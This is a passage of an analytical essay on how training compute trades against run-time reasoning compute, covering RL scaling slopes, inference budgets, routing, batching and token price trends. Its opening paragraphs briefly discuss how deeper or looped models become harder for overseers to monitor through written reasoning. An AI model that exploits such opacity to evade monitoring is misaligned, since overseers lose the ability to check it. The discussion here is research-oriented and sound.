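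The number of layers in open models has grown slowly, and Redwood Research estimates that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of that growth. It also notes that OpenAI's Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models, and that the public evidence fits a deeper architecture. The cause is unclear, and training that changes how a model writes could also make it harder to monitor without adding depth.

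Looped models can be partly inspected. Ouro can produce a prediction after every loop, as Schwarzschild's maze network did after every pass, and Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's successive predictions track its final answer more faithfully than written reasoning does. An overseer could use these predictions to watch the answer form. However, the maze network's outputs didn't reveal its method, even though a maze can be solved in far fewer ways than a question put to a language model.

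## What published scores of reasoning models show

Jones could measure an exchange rate in Hex because he trained every network himself and knew how much compute each one had used. Outsiders studying reasoning models have to estimate rates from company charts and public leaderboards. Models that differ in training compute usually also differ in size, data, training method and release date, and companies often keep the training figures secret. Scores also depend on how many tokens and attempts the tester allowed. The choice of tests favours reinforcement learning too because, as Ord points out, it only works for skills with results that a program can check, and most benchmarks measure those skills. These estimates may get the rough size of an effect right without showing what caused it.

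### The slopes in OpenAI's charts

The charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1 plot its AIME score against reinforcement learning compute and against compute per problem, on logarithmic compute axes without numbers. Ord estimates in the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each of these axes covers almost exactly a factor of 100.

Over that range, extra compute per problem raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The gains for each order of magnitude are

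$$\frac{80-20}{2} = 30 \text{ points (inference)}, \qquad \frac{66-33}{2} = 16.5 \text{ points (reinforcement learning)}$$

At 16.5 points per order of magnitude, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord reads the reinforcement learning slope as half the inference slope, so he doubles two orders of magnitude to four and gets 10,000 times as much. His figure is better supported if the lines are the middle part of S-shaped curves, as he assumes. Log odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) turn a standard S-curve into a straight line. In log odds, the inference slope is 2.02 times the reinforcement learning slope, and going from 20 to 80 percent takes 4.0 orders of magnitude more reinforcement learning.

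A chart from the launch of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, shows a similar result. On another version of AIME, the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points per tenfold increase, so a 60-point gain would take about 7,000 times the compute.

Ord estimates that a model with a tenth of the reinforcement learning needs about three times the tokens to keep up, compared with 15 times the search in Hex. He checks this against pairs of released models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needs roughly three times as many tokens to match o3. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. The GPT-5 comparison can't confirm the rate, because Ord has no figure for GPT-5's reinforcement learning and infers a further tenfold increase from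 the token gap itself. The comparison of o1 and o3 is weak evidence too, since OpenAI may have improved other things between the two models, in which case the extra reinforcement learning was worth less than a threefold increase in tokens.

Ord connects the shallow slope to how little a model learns from reinforcement learning, which gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as predicting text. But a constant inefficiency would only shift the curve sideways. The curve flattens if training becomes less efficient as it continues, and longer answers are one possible reason. R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps then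 rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. A developer could avoid this by capping the length of answers, but that could cut off solutions to the hardest problems.

### Cheap gains and expensive ones

Poor returns from scaling reinforcement learning didn't matter much at first, because it used so little compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pre-training. OpenAI could then reach the same performance with a third of the tokens on every query.

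Using more reinforcement learning to reduce inference compute becomes less worthwhile as reinforcement learning compute catches up with pre-training compute, which a chart from xAI suggests happened with Grok 4 in July 2025. If each uses 1 unit, ten times the reinforcement learning raises training compute from 2 units to 11, a 5.5-fold increase. If that cuts inference compute to about a third, total compute falls only if the model would otherwise have used more than 13 units for inference over its lifetime, more than six times its original training compute.

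Ord also estimates what it would take to match a step from one GPT generation to the next, each of which used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the last. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, he takes such a step to be worth 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many orders of magnitude, or a million times the compute. But by Jones's own rate, a hundredfold increase in training is worth about 225 times the search, which would lower the million to about 50,000. The low end of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, 100 times, would lower it to 10,000. All three figures rely on rates from other settings, partly from small networks playing Hex. Even a 10,000-fold increase is far out of reach for a company whose reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as its pre-training, so the lower figures still support Ord's conclusion that reinforcement learning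 alone won't soon deliver another such step.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord expected only a slight slowdown that year. He thought companies could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and tenfold again after that. At his exchange rate, the two increases together would help about as much as using ten times as many tokens at run time.

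### Dividing the credit

Earlier in October 2025, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had credited about half of the improvement to reinforcement learning, based on Sonnet 3.7's scores with thinking switched off. But even in that mode, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much reasoning as the earlier model. Ord instead drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different reasoning lengths and measured how far the earlier model fell below that line at the length it used. He credited that gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

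| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice AIME problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If Anthropic also improved the starting model in other ways, reinforcement learning contributed even less at equal length. But the last column doesn't show what longer reasoning could have achieved alone. On MATH, Sonnet 3.7 used up to 30 times as many tokens, and Ord says that reinforcement learning taught it to use them productively. Most of the gain needed both the training and the tokens, so how much to credit to each is partly a matter of definition.

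### Epoch's reply and the missing plateau

Epoch AI agreed with Ord in February 2026 that, on tasks a model can already solve by working longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning. It thought he might be underrating inference, because his figures mostly leave out gains from sampling many attempts. But it advised caution about the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on slopes estimated from a few points on charts with unnumbered axes. Scaling trends are also often sensitive to details that outsiders can't see.

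Epoch AI's main objection was that better algorithms can change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1. If a better method doubled the slope in OpenAI's chart, ten times the reinforcement learning would improve scores about as much as ten times the tokens, and raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take about 100 times the compute. The study used far less compute than the training of o1 or o3 did, so its result may not hold at that scale. Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of total training. That is plausible, but Epoch AI has no measurement from a later frontier model to support it.

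Another objection is that an exchange rate between training and inference compute applies only to scores that both can reach. If Ord's rate held everywhere, a version of o3 with a ten-thousandth of its reinforcement learning could match the finished model by using 100 times as many tokens. Critics doubt this because they think training raises the score at which extra tokens stop helping. Epoch AI similarly says that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that it couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

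*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, by Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, provides a partial test by comparing conventional models given five attempts at each question with the average single attempt of reasoning models. A conventional model solved a question if any of its five attempts was right. On GPQA, the weakest conventional model, GPT-4o, reached 74.2 percent with five attempts, against 77.7 percent for the best reasoning model with one. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76 percent of the time, and the small gap is weak evidence about reasoning.

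Guessing helps much less on 3SAT, where a model must find on/off values that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. Five attempts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 12.9 to 25.7 percent and GPT-4o from 13.0 to 35.1, while OpenAI's o3-mini solved 96.1 percent in a single attempt. When Balachandran and colleagues tried up to 50 times as many calls, conventional models approached reasoning models in some cases but gained less on highly complex problems. These results favour the critics, although repeated sampling isn't the same as letting an untrained model write one very long answer.

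### Token counts across many models

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for plateaus in results published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results of four tests into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. In every half-year of releases, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Later models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and the token count at the best score mostly rose, but the model that used the most tokens usually didn't score highest. Each band contains different models, so the curve doesn't show how any one model's score would change with a larger token budget.

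The exchange rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude on GPQA Diamond comes from the same analysis and should be 1.16. The 1.4 may be a mistake in converting the ratio of the token counts, 14.4, to orders of magnitude. The correct figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

The figure is less certain than either number makes it look because the analysis groups models into training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide. If the lower edges of two bands are a factor of ten apart, a model in one may have anywhere from 3 to 32 times the training compute of a model in the other. A 14.4-fold difference in tokens would then correspond to an exchange rate between about 6 and 200. The value is probably near the middle of this range, since the bands' midpoints are a factor of ten apart.

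A cleaner comparison uses two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took nine times the training compute. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests how assistants deal with customers and use tools, the smaller model gained more. Each of these gains is calculated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

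Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but the two models' scores suggest the opposite. If the smaller model gains less from each extra token on hard tests, it needs more tokens to catch up there and may never do so. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern with PaLM 2 on hard mathematics problems.

The pair also shows how much the conversion from tokens to FLOP can vary. For each token, the smaller model uses only 3.6 billion of its weights and the larger uses only 5.1 billion, so the larger needs only about 1.4 times the compute per token. If compute per token differed by the same ratio in the GPQA comparison, a 14-fold difference in tokens would be a tenfold difference in inference FLOP, about twice what Ord's rule of thumb for model size gives.

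### Far beyond the usual token budget

The UK's AI Security Institute avoided some of these confounds by running the tests itself. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic the same tools and very large budgets. Each model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and when its working text passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier parts. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

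| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
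| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small only because its budget barely grew. On SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing. None of the tests came near the gain of 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's reading of o1, but the units differ because these budgets also count the text that a model rereads before each step. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models.

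The scores also count a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the tester told the model whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 without this feedback. A user with no way to check answers would gain less than the table shows.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. That fits the critics' view that better models have higher plateaus, though the newer models differ from the older ones in much more than reinforcement learning. In separate tests of hacking skill, all ten models, the newest from April 2026, were still improving at 50 million tokens.

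Most published curves stop at much smaller budgets. Ord notes that they end before a model fills its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that is a million tokens. Once the window is full, the model has to continue from a compressed summary of its own work, and Ord guesses that each extra token then helps a little less. The hacking results show that models can keep gaining after many such summaries, but they don't show whether the gains slow down.

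### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Balachandran and colleagues found that an unusually long answer could mean that the model was struggling. All the reasoning models did worse on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions despite writing more tokens on them. This doesn't show that the extra tokens hurt accuracy, because the models might have done even worse with fewer. Comparisons between models are also weak evidence about the effect of extra tokens. On AIME 2025, R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about the same accuracy, which mainly shows that R1 is wordier.

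Better evidence comes from making the same model reason for longer on the same questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) finds that models stay accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reason at length, but become less accurate on some tasks designed to bring out failures. Longer reasoning did little harm on older tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. More training and more run-time compute therefore seem to cause different kinds of errors, so a developer who replaces one with the other may see new errors as well as fewer of the old ones.

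Models can also lose a good answer during a long run. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, models sometimes reached a correct answer on HealthBench and then replaced it with a worse one, so scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results. On SWE-Bench Pro, they kept their correct answers. Running tests may have helped, since a model can check code that way but can't easily check medical advice.

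Training can turn harmful extra reasoning into useful reasoning. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), the accuracy of an untrained model that answers questions about audio collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After reinforcement learning that also rewarded the reasoning process, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, far less than o1 or o3 use. Extra tokens cannot replace the training for such a model, because without it they only make the answers worse.

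### More compute per task, or larger tasks

A model may use more compute because it needs more for the same task or because it is doing a larger task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes telling these apart by comparing the model's cost with what a person would charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people charge $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $2. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $20, compute has risen tenfold, but the cost is still 2 percent of the human price. If the old model needs $60 to do a two-hour task, its cost has risen to 30 percent of the human price, and further gains of that kind will soon make it more expensive than a person.

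Redwood Research expects a model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which each further gain takes more and more compute. A better model would mainly move that point toward longer tasks. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad as a likely exception. Its charts use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence for the claim.

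AIME problems stay the same size, so the hundredfold increase in Ord's chart comes entirely from using more compute on the same tasks. That makes it a poor guide to how compute use will rise when a model moves from answering questions to carrying out projects. The results of McFadyen and colleagues somewhat support Redwood Research's view. On all six tests they compared this way, newer models solved more tasks than older ones. On four of the six, the newer models also used fewer output tokens on the tasks they could solve. On the other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, token use did not change significantly.

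The distinction suggests a direct test, comparing growth in the cost of running the best models with growth in the length of the tasks they can do. If both double in the same time, the cost stays a constant share of what a person would be paid for the same work. Ord has made this comparison on tasks from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI objects that he includes only models that were the best available at release, so his comparison leaves out how much more cheaply later models do the same tasks.

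## How usage, speed and token prices set the split in practice

Developers seldom know the exchange rate between training and run-time compute precisely enough to calculate the cheapest split, but they usually have some idea of how often people will request a task and what each answer costs. If a one-off training cost *F* saves *s* on every later query, the developer recovers it after *F*/*s* queries. With *F* at $10,000 and *s* at one cent, that takes a million queries, which is one day for a service with a million requests a day and 500 years for one with 2,000 requests a year.

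Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on large workloads in *Agent in a Bottle*. They gave AI agents millions of unlabelled items and asked each agent to build something cheap to process them all, such as a small trained model or a program. Each agent had ten hours, one graphics chip and a budget of 5 million tokens. One workload has 2.62 million pairs of a shopper's search and a product, and the task is to label each product as an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The score runs from 0 to 1 and weights the four labels equally.

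| Method | One-off cost | Token cost per pair | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask Claude Opus 5, a large Anthropic model, about each pair | none | 0.66 cents | 0.609 |
| Ask Jev, a model designed for cheap, repetitive queries | none | 0.004 cents | 0.531 |
| Use the tool that Opus 5 built | $26.28 | almost none | 0.499 |
| Use the tool that GLM 5.3 Flash, a much cheaper model, built | $0.83 | almost none | 0.472 |

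The tool Opus 5 built becomes cheaper than asking Opus 5 directly after about 4,000 pairs, or 0.15 percent of the workload, and cheaper than Jev after about 650,000. A shop with a few hundred pairs is better off asking Opus 5, while a shop with millions can consider a purpose-built tool. At that volume the choice depends mostly on quality, because the tool's $26 and the $105 for running Jev on everything are both tiny next to the $17,273 for Opus 5. If the tool's lower score costs the shop more than 0.66 cents a pair in lost sales, the tool never pays off against Opus 5, however many pairs there are.

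These costs count only tokens. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, ten hours on the graphics chip would add $20 and move the break-even with Opus 5 to about 7,000 pairs. The cost of failed attempts also belongs in *F*. Across ten models and three workloads, 48 of 60 tools scored clearly below what the same model achieved by answering directly. In 31 of the 60 runs, the agent did worse than a fixed script that used the same token budget to collect labels from GLM 5.3 Flash and train a very small model on them.

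### Problems that come up again

Storing answers is a simpler way to reuse earlier computation than training a small model. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Tom Cunningham points out that a recurring problem needs to be reasoned through only once. A provider can then store the exact answer, reuse it for a similar question, switch to a cheaper model or train the next model on the solution. Knowledge found in one run can also help with later problems. Cunningham therefore expects much of the spending on run-time reasoning to be temporary.

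How much a service saves by storing answers depends on how often questions repeat. Suppose it receives a million questions, only 100,000 of them distinct, and reasoning costs 10 cents a question. Storing every answer cuts the bill from $100,000 to $10,000. If all the questions differ, it saves nothing. A coding agent working in a company's own files rarely gets exactly the same problem twice, but it often gets the same kinds of problem. Training on past solutions can help with these even when stored answers can't. Run-time search should therefore remain in use longest for problems that are both valuable and unlike earlier ones.

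### Waiting for the answer

An answer can be cheap but take too long to generate. In a single chain of reasoning, the model generates each token from the ones before it, so extra chips don't let it write the end of the chain before the middle. Providers can speed this up somewhat with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, but the chain still has to be generated in order.

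Separate attempts can run in parallel. At 50 tokens a second, one chain of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds, while ten parallel chains of 1,000 tokens take 20 seconds and use roughly the same compute. But the ten chains can't build on each other's results, and the system needs a way to choose among their answers. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a vote among short chains was faster than one long chain but used more tokens for the same accuracy.

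Speed also depends on how many users share a chip. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that a chip produces the most tokens when it serves many users at once, because language models rely on matrix multiplication, which benefits from batching requests. Batching helps partly because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every forward pass, and all the requests in a batch can share that read. The table assumes that reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and that each user adds half a millisecond.

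| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Chip time per token | Wait for 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95 | 10.5 ms | 105 seconds |
| 20 | 50 | 1.0 ms | 200 seconds |
| 100 | 17 | 0.6 ms | 600 seconds |

Going from one user to 20 doubles the wait and cuts the cost by a factor of ten. Going from 20 to 100 triples the wait but cuts the cost by only another 40 percent. With 20 users, the shared reading takes up half of the chip time, so even an unlimited batch could cut the cost by at most half. In this example, a provider that sells 50 tokens a second instead of 17 would have to charge about 1.7 times as much to cover its chip time.

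Run-time compute is a worse substitute for training compute when waiting time is counted as well as FLOP. On GPQA, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens to reach the same score. If the larger model writes 2,000 tokens at 50 a second, the user waits 40 seconds. The smaller model needs 28,000 tokens, which takes more than nine minutes at the same speed, or about three if it runs three times as fast. A company with impatient users therefore has a reason to use more training compute, even when having a smaller model reason for longer would cost less.

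Epoch AI notes that a few years ago, a model was fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. Now agents run models in long loops where nobody reads each step, so a model that runs twice as fast can finish the job in about half the time, not counting the time its tools take.

Long inputs add a delay before the first new token appears. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page includes tests from September 2026 of how this delay grows with input length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, it grew with the square of the length, so doubling the text meant about four times the wait. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew nearly in proportion to the length. An agent that collects a lot of material as it works would therefore slow down much more with these OpenAI models than with the Anthropic ones.

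### Effort settings, routing and price tiers

Companies let customers decide much of this trade-off. An effort setting controls how long a reasoning model reasons, so the same weights can give both short and long answers. Customers can also choose among models of different sizes, or use a router, a program that sends each request to the model best suited to it.

Suppose the flagship model costs 5 cents a request, a small model costs 0.1 cents, and the small one can handle 80 percent of requests. Perfect routing brings the average cost to 1.08 cents, nearly a fivefold saving. Almost all of that cost comes from the hard requests, so even if the small model were free, the average would drop only to one cent.

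The evidence on routing comes mostly from benchmarks. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that no model of 2026 leads on every kind of task, and that simple routing recovers the best result for each kind. It also finds that the cheapest tier of models matches the previous quarter's flagships on most tests of professional and agentic work. But customers' requests don't come labeled by category, as benchmark questions do. Snell and colleagues needed 2,048 attempts at each question to estimate its difficulty. A router that judged requests with similar care would use far more compute than it saved, so a practical router has to guess from the text of the request alone.

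Models can differ widely in how much hardware each agent needs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once with Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Fable agent therefore takes up as much hardware as roughly 30 to 60 DeepSeek agents. A hard task may still justify the larger model, but on an easy one the few tokens it saves are not worth the extra hardware.

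Providers use price tiers to let customers trade speed for price. A batch tier charges less to customers who will wait, which lets the provider fill large batches and use chips that would otherwise sit idle. A fast tier uses smaller batches and should cost more per token. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) lists batch tiers, volume discounts and cheaper rates for text the model has already processed among the reasons customers may pay less than the posted price. Companies rarely publish what large customers pay, but posted prices probably overstate the cost of run-time compute for heavy users.

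### Where the laboratories' compute goes

OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research and development took the larger share. The 2025 split looks like the parity that Erdil predicted, but research and development covers much more than training the models that customers use. Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. It finds the same pattern at other laboratories. If final runs were still a minority of research compute in 2025, they took less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute.

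Like training, experiments are a one-time expense for OpenAI that can improve every later answer. But nobody has measured how much run-time compute an experiment replaces, so Erdil's rule gives no target for them.

Growth complicates the comparison further, because a laboratory trains a model on this year's chips and serves it on next year's much larger stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Averaging the start and end of each year gives about 245,000 for 2024 and 1.06 million for 2025. If two-thirds of the 2024 capacity went to research and development, that work used the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s for a year. Serving users in 2025 took about 530,000.

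For models developed in 2024 and served in 2025, inference would have used more than three times as much compute as development. OpenAI also served models that it developed during 2025, so the ratio is probably between that and one to one. Under Erdil's formula with α = β, a three-to-one split needs only 15 percent more compute than the ideal split, so these figures are compatible with a company that balances the two sensibly, but also with one that bought what compute it could and divided it by internal bargaining.

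Researchers now use finished models too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about once a month. Those agents run on inference compute, but their use would be classed as research. If the trend continues, the split between research and serving will become a worse guide to the split between training and running models.

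AI hardware has shifted toward running models. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's November 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with those sold up to the same quarter of 2026. Their combined capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while their combined peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in inference, grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity to run agents per unit of peak speed therefore rose by about 77 percent.

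*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes Epoch AI's index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once when each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic speed, memory size and how quickly data moves within and between chips. Nvidia's GB300 scores eight times as high as the older H200 on this index, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the agent capacity in mid-2026 and half of the peak arithmetic.

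Memory matters so much because of the stored context. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If text the model has already processed costs a tenth of the input price, the weight Sonthalia and colleagues give it, then each request costs about 10 cents for its 262,000 stored tokens and at most 2 cents for its 1,000 new ones. On a long job, most of an agent's bill is for keeping its history available, which a count of reasoning tokens leaves out.

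The 4.6-fold figure is based on the chips' theoretical performance. iXBT reports that the GB300 reached only about half its predicted throughput when Epoch AI tested it on Kimi K3. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

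Demand may have grown faster still. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argued that if current trends continued, the price of access to the best models would rise for those willing to pay, and everyday users would move to smaller and cheaper ones. Posted prices haven't clearly risen. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cut or froze their prices within six weeks in 2026. A shortage could still lead to tighter usage limits without raising posted prices.

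### Prices per token and prices per task

Estimates of how fast inference is getting cheaper depend heavily on what the analyst holds constant. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the price of an input token fell about 60-fold from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, which works out to halving every year. This understates the change, because Luna is also far more capable than GPT-3. A Stanford report cited by PYMNTS instead followed the cheapest model at the level of GPT-3.5 at any given time, and found that the price per million tokens fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

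Zhu covers the whole market, using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of model ability estimated from thousands of benchmark scores. The price of any given model hardly moved between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for the rising ability of the models on sale, prices per token fell about 40 percent a year (95 percent interval about 10 to 59 percent). Half of the total change came in two months when strong new models arrived, and the adjusted index did not fall between January and July 2026.

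The cost of a task depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price per token. Roodman and Emberson of Epoch AI, whose study Stewart summarises, calculated the full cost, including reasoning tokens, of reaching a given benchmark score with the cheapest model available at each moment. That cost has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Fall per year |
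| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a given model, per token (Zhu) | the model | 1.07-fold |
| Whole market, per token (Zhu) | estimated ability | 1.7-fold |
| Input tokens, GPT-3 to GPT-5.6 Luna (*From BERT to Frontier Agents*) | nothing | 2-fold |
| Cheapest model at the level of GPT-3.5, per token (PYMNTS) | one level of ability | 19-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a score, per task (Stewart) | a benchmark score | 13-fold |

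The fast measures probably differ from the slow ones mostly because they follow the cheapest model instead of the whole market. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes that real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week, so they save less than the fastest figures imply. Other work that follows a fixed benchmark level also finds that prices fall rapidly. Zhu cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who put the fall at fivefold to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI gives the same range as a rough estimate.

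Roodman and Emberson's most striking example comes from GPQA Diamond. Pplware reports that the cost of answering 81 percent of its questions correctly fell from about 30 cents a question with an early-2025 model from OpenAI's o3 series to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold drop in less than 18 months. But GPQA is a well-known multiple-choice test, and companies may train their models to do well on it. The rate also varies by task, with costs falling 50 to 52 percent a quarter on mathematics and 39 to 43 percent on games and puzzles. Costs fell fastest, at 66 percent a quarter, when a model had only just reached a given score. Two years after that, they were falling 32 percent a quarter, which is still almost a fivefold drop in a year.

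Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data did not establish a decline. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, and those counts covered only 14 of the 87 models that had been the cheapest at some level in Epoch AI's data. Little public data exists on how many tokens models used in earlier years.

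The price per token can rise while the price of a given result falls. Between o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the output tokens needed for the same FrontierMath score fell 8.6-fold, from 43 million to 5 million, but Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell only about threefold. Each token must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, so an index of token prices would show a large increase.

The cost of a task sometimes falls by more than the price per token. Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than Opus 5. If it also needed a quarter fewer tokens for a task, the task would cost 40 percent less, twice the cut in the token price. If it needed a quarter more tokens, the task would cost the same as before. Xataka notes that subscribers can feel their credits run out sooner with each new flagship, even as the cost of any given result falls.

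Much of the disagreement between Ord and Epoch AI over whether long reasoning is a lasting burden is about whether the task stays the same or gets harder as models improve. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. A customer who wants only that task done can wait for the price to fall, but one who always wants the hardest task that any model can do will pay the initial price for a new task each year.

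Falling prices also change the break-even calculation, because each query that training replaces would soon have been cheaper anyway. Suppose a task comes up *q* times a quarter and the saving per query shrinks by 47 percent each quarter. The total that training can ever save is

$$qs\,(1 + 0.53 + 0.53^2 + \dots) = \frac{qs}{0.47} \approx 2.1\,qs$$

In the example with *F* at $10,000 and *s* at one cent, the training now pays off only if the service gets at least 470,000 queries a quarter. With constant prices, any steady volume would eventually pay for the training. The constant-price calculation is still a good guide for a customer who stays with one model at a nearly fixed price.

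### Which pressures reach the weights

A company can respond to the cost of long answers during training with a length penalty, a cap on answer length during reinforcement learning, a smaller network or distillation onto short answers. These methods change the weights, so they can change the algorithm that the network learns. After training, the company can use routing, batch tiers, stored answers and lower spending limits. These affect only how much of the model's search ability gets used, and a customer can reverse them the next day.

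Effort settings can work with or without changing a model's weights. Muennighoff and colleagues shortened s1's reasoning by cutting it off, which required no training. A company can also train a model to reason briefly when a request asks for low effort, which does change the weights. But training for several effort levels also includes practice at long reasoning, so it is less likely to remove the model's ability to search at length than a length penalty on every answer.

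Pressure on model size affects training most reliably, because developers have to choose the size first. Google trained Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, while the Chinchilla rule would have called for about 60 billion with the same training compute. Google used 85 percent fewer weights so that the model would need 85 percent less compute for every token it generates. That is one small model from 2024, and most companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, so it doesn't establish a typical reduction for the industry. Ruiloba Portilla did find models getting smaller in the public data. Epoch AI thinks a model probably needs some minimum number of weights to be a capable general agent, however its developer trains it.

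A small model has less room to store heuristics and to search within one forward pass, but its tokens cost less, so it can write out a longer search for the same money. Shrinking a model therefore needn't push it toward stored answers the way a length penalty might. A company that shrinks the model and also penalises long answers restricts search both within the forward pass and in the written output.

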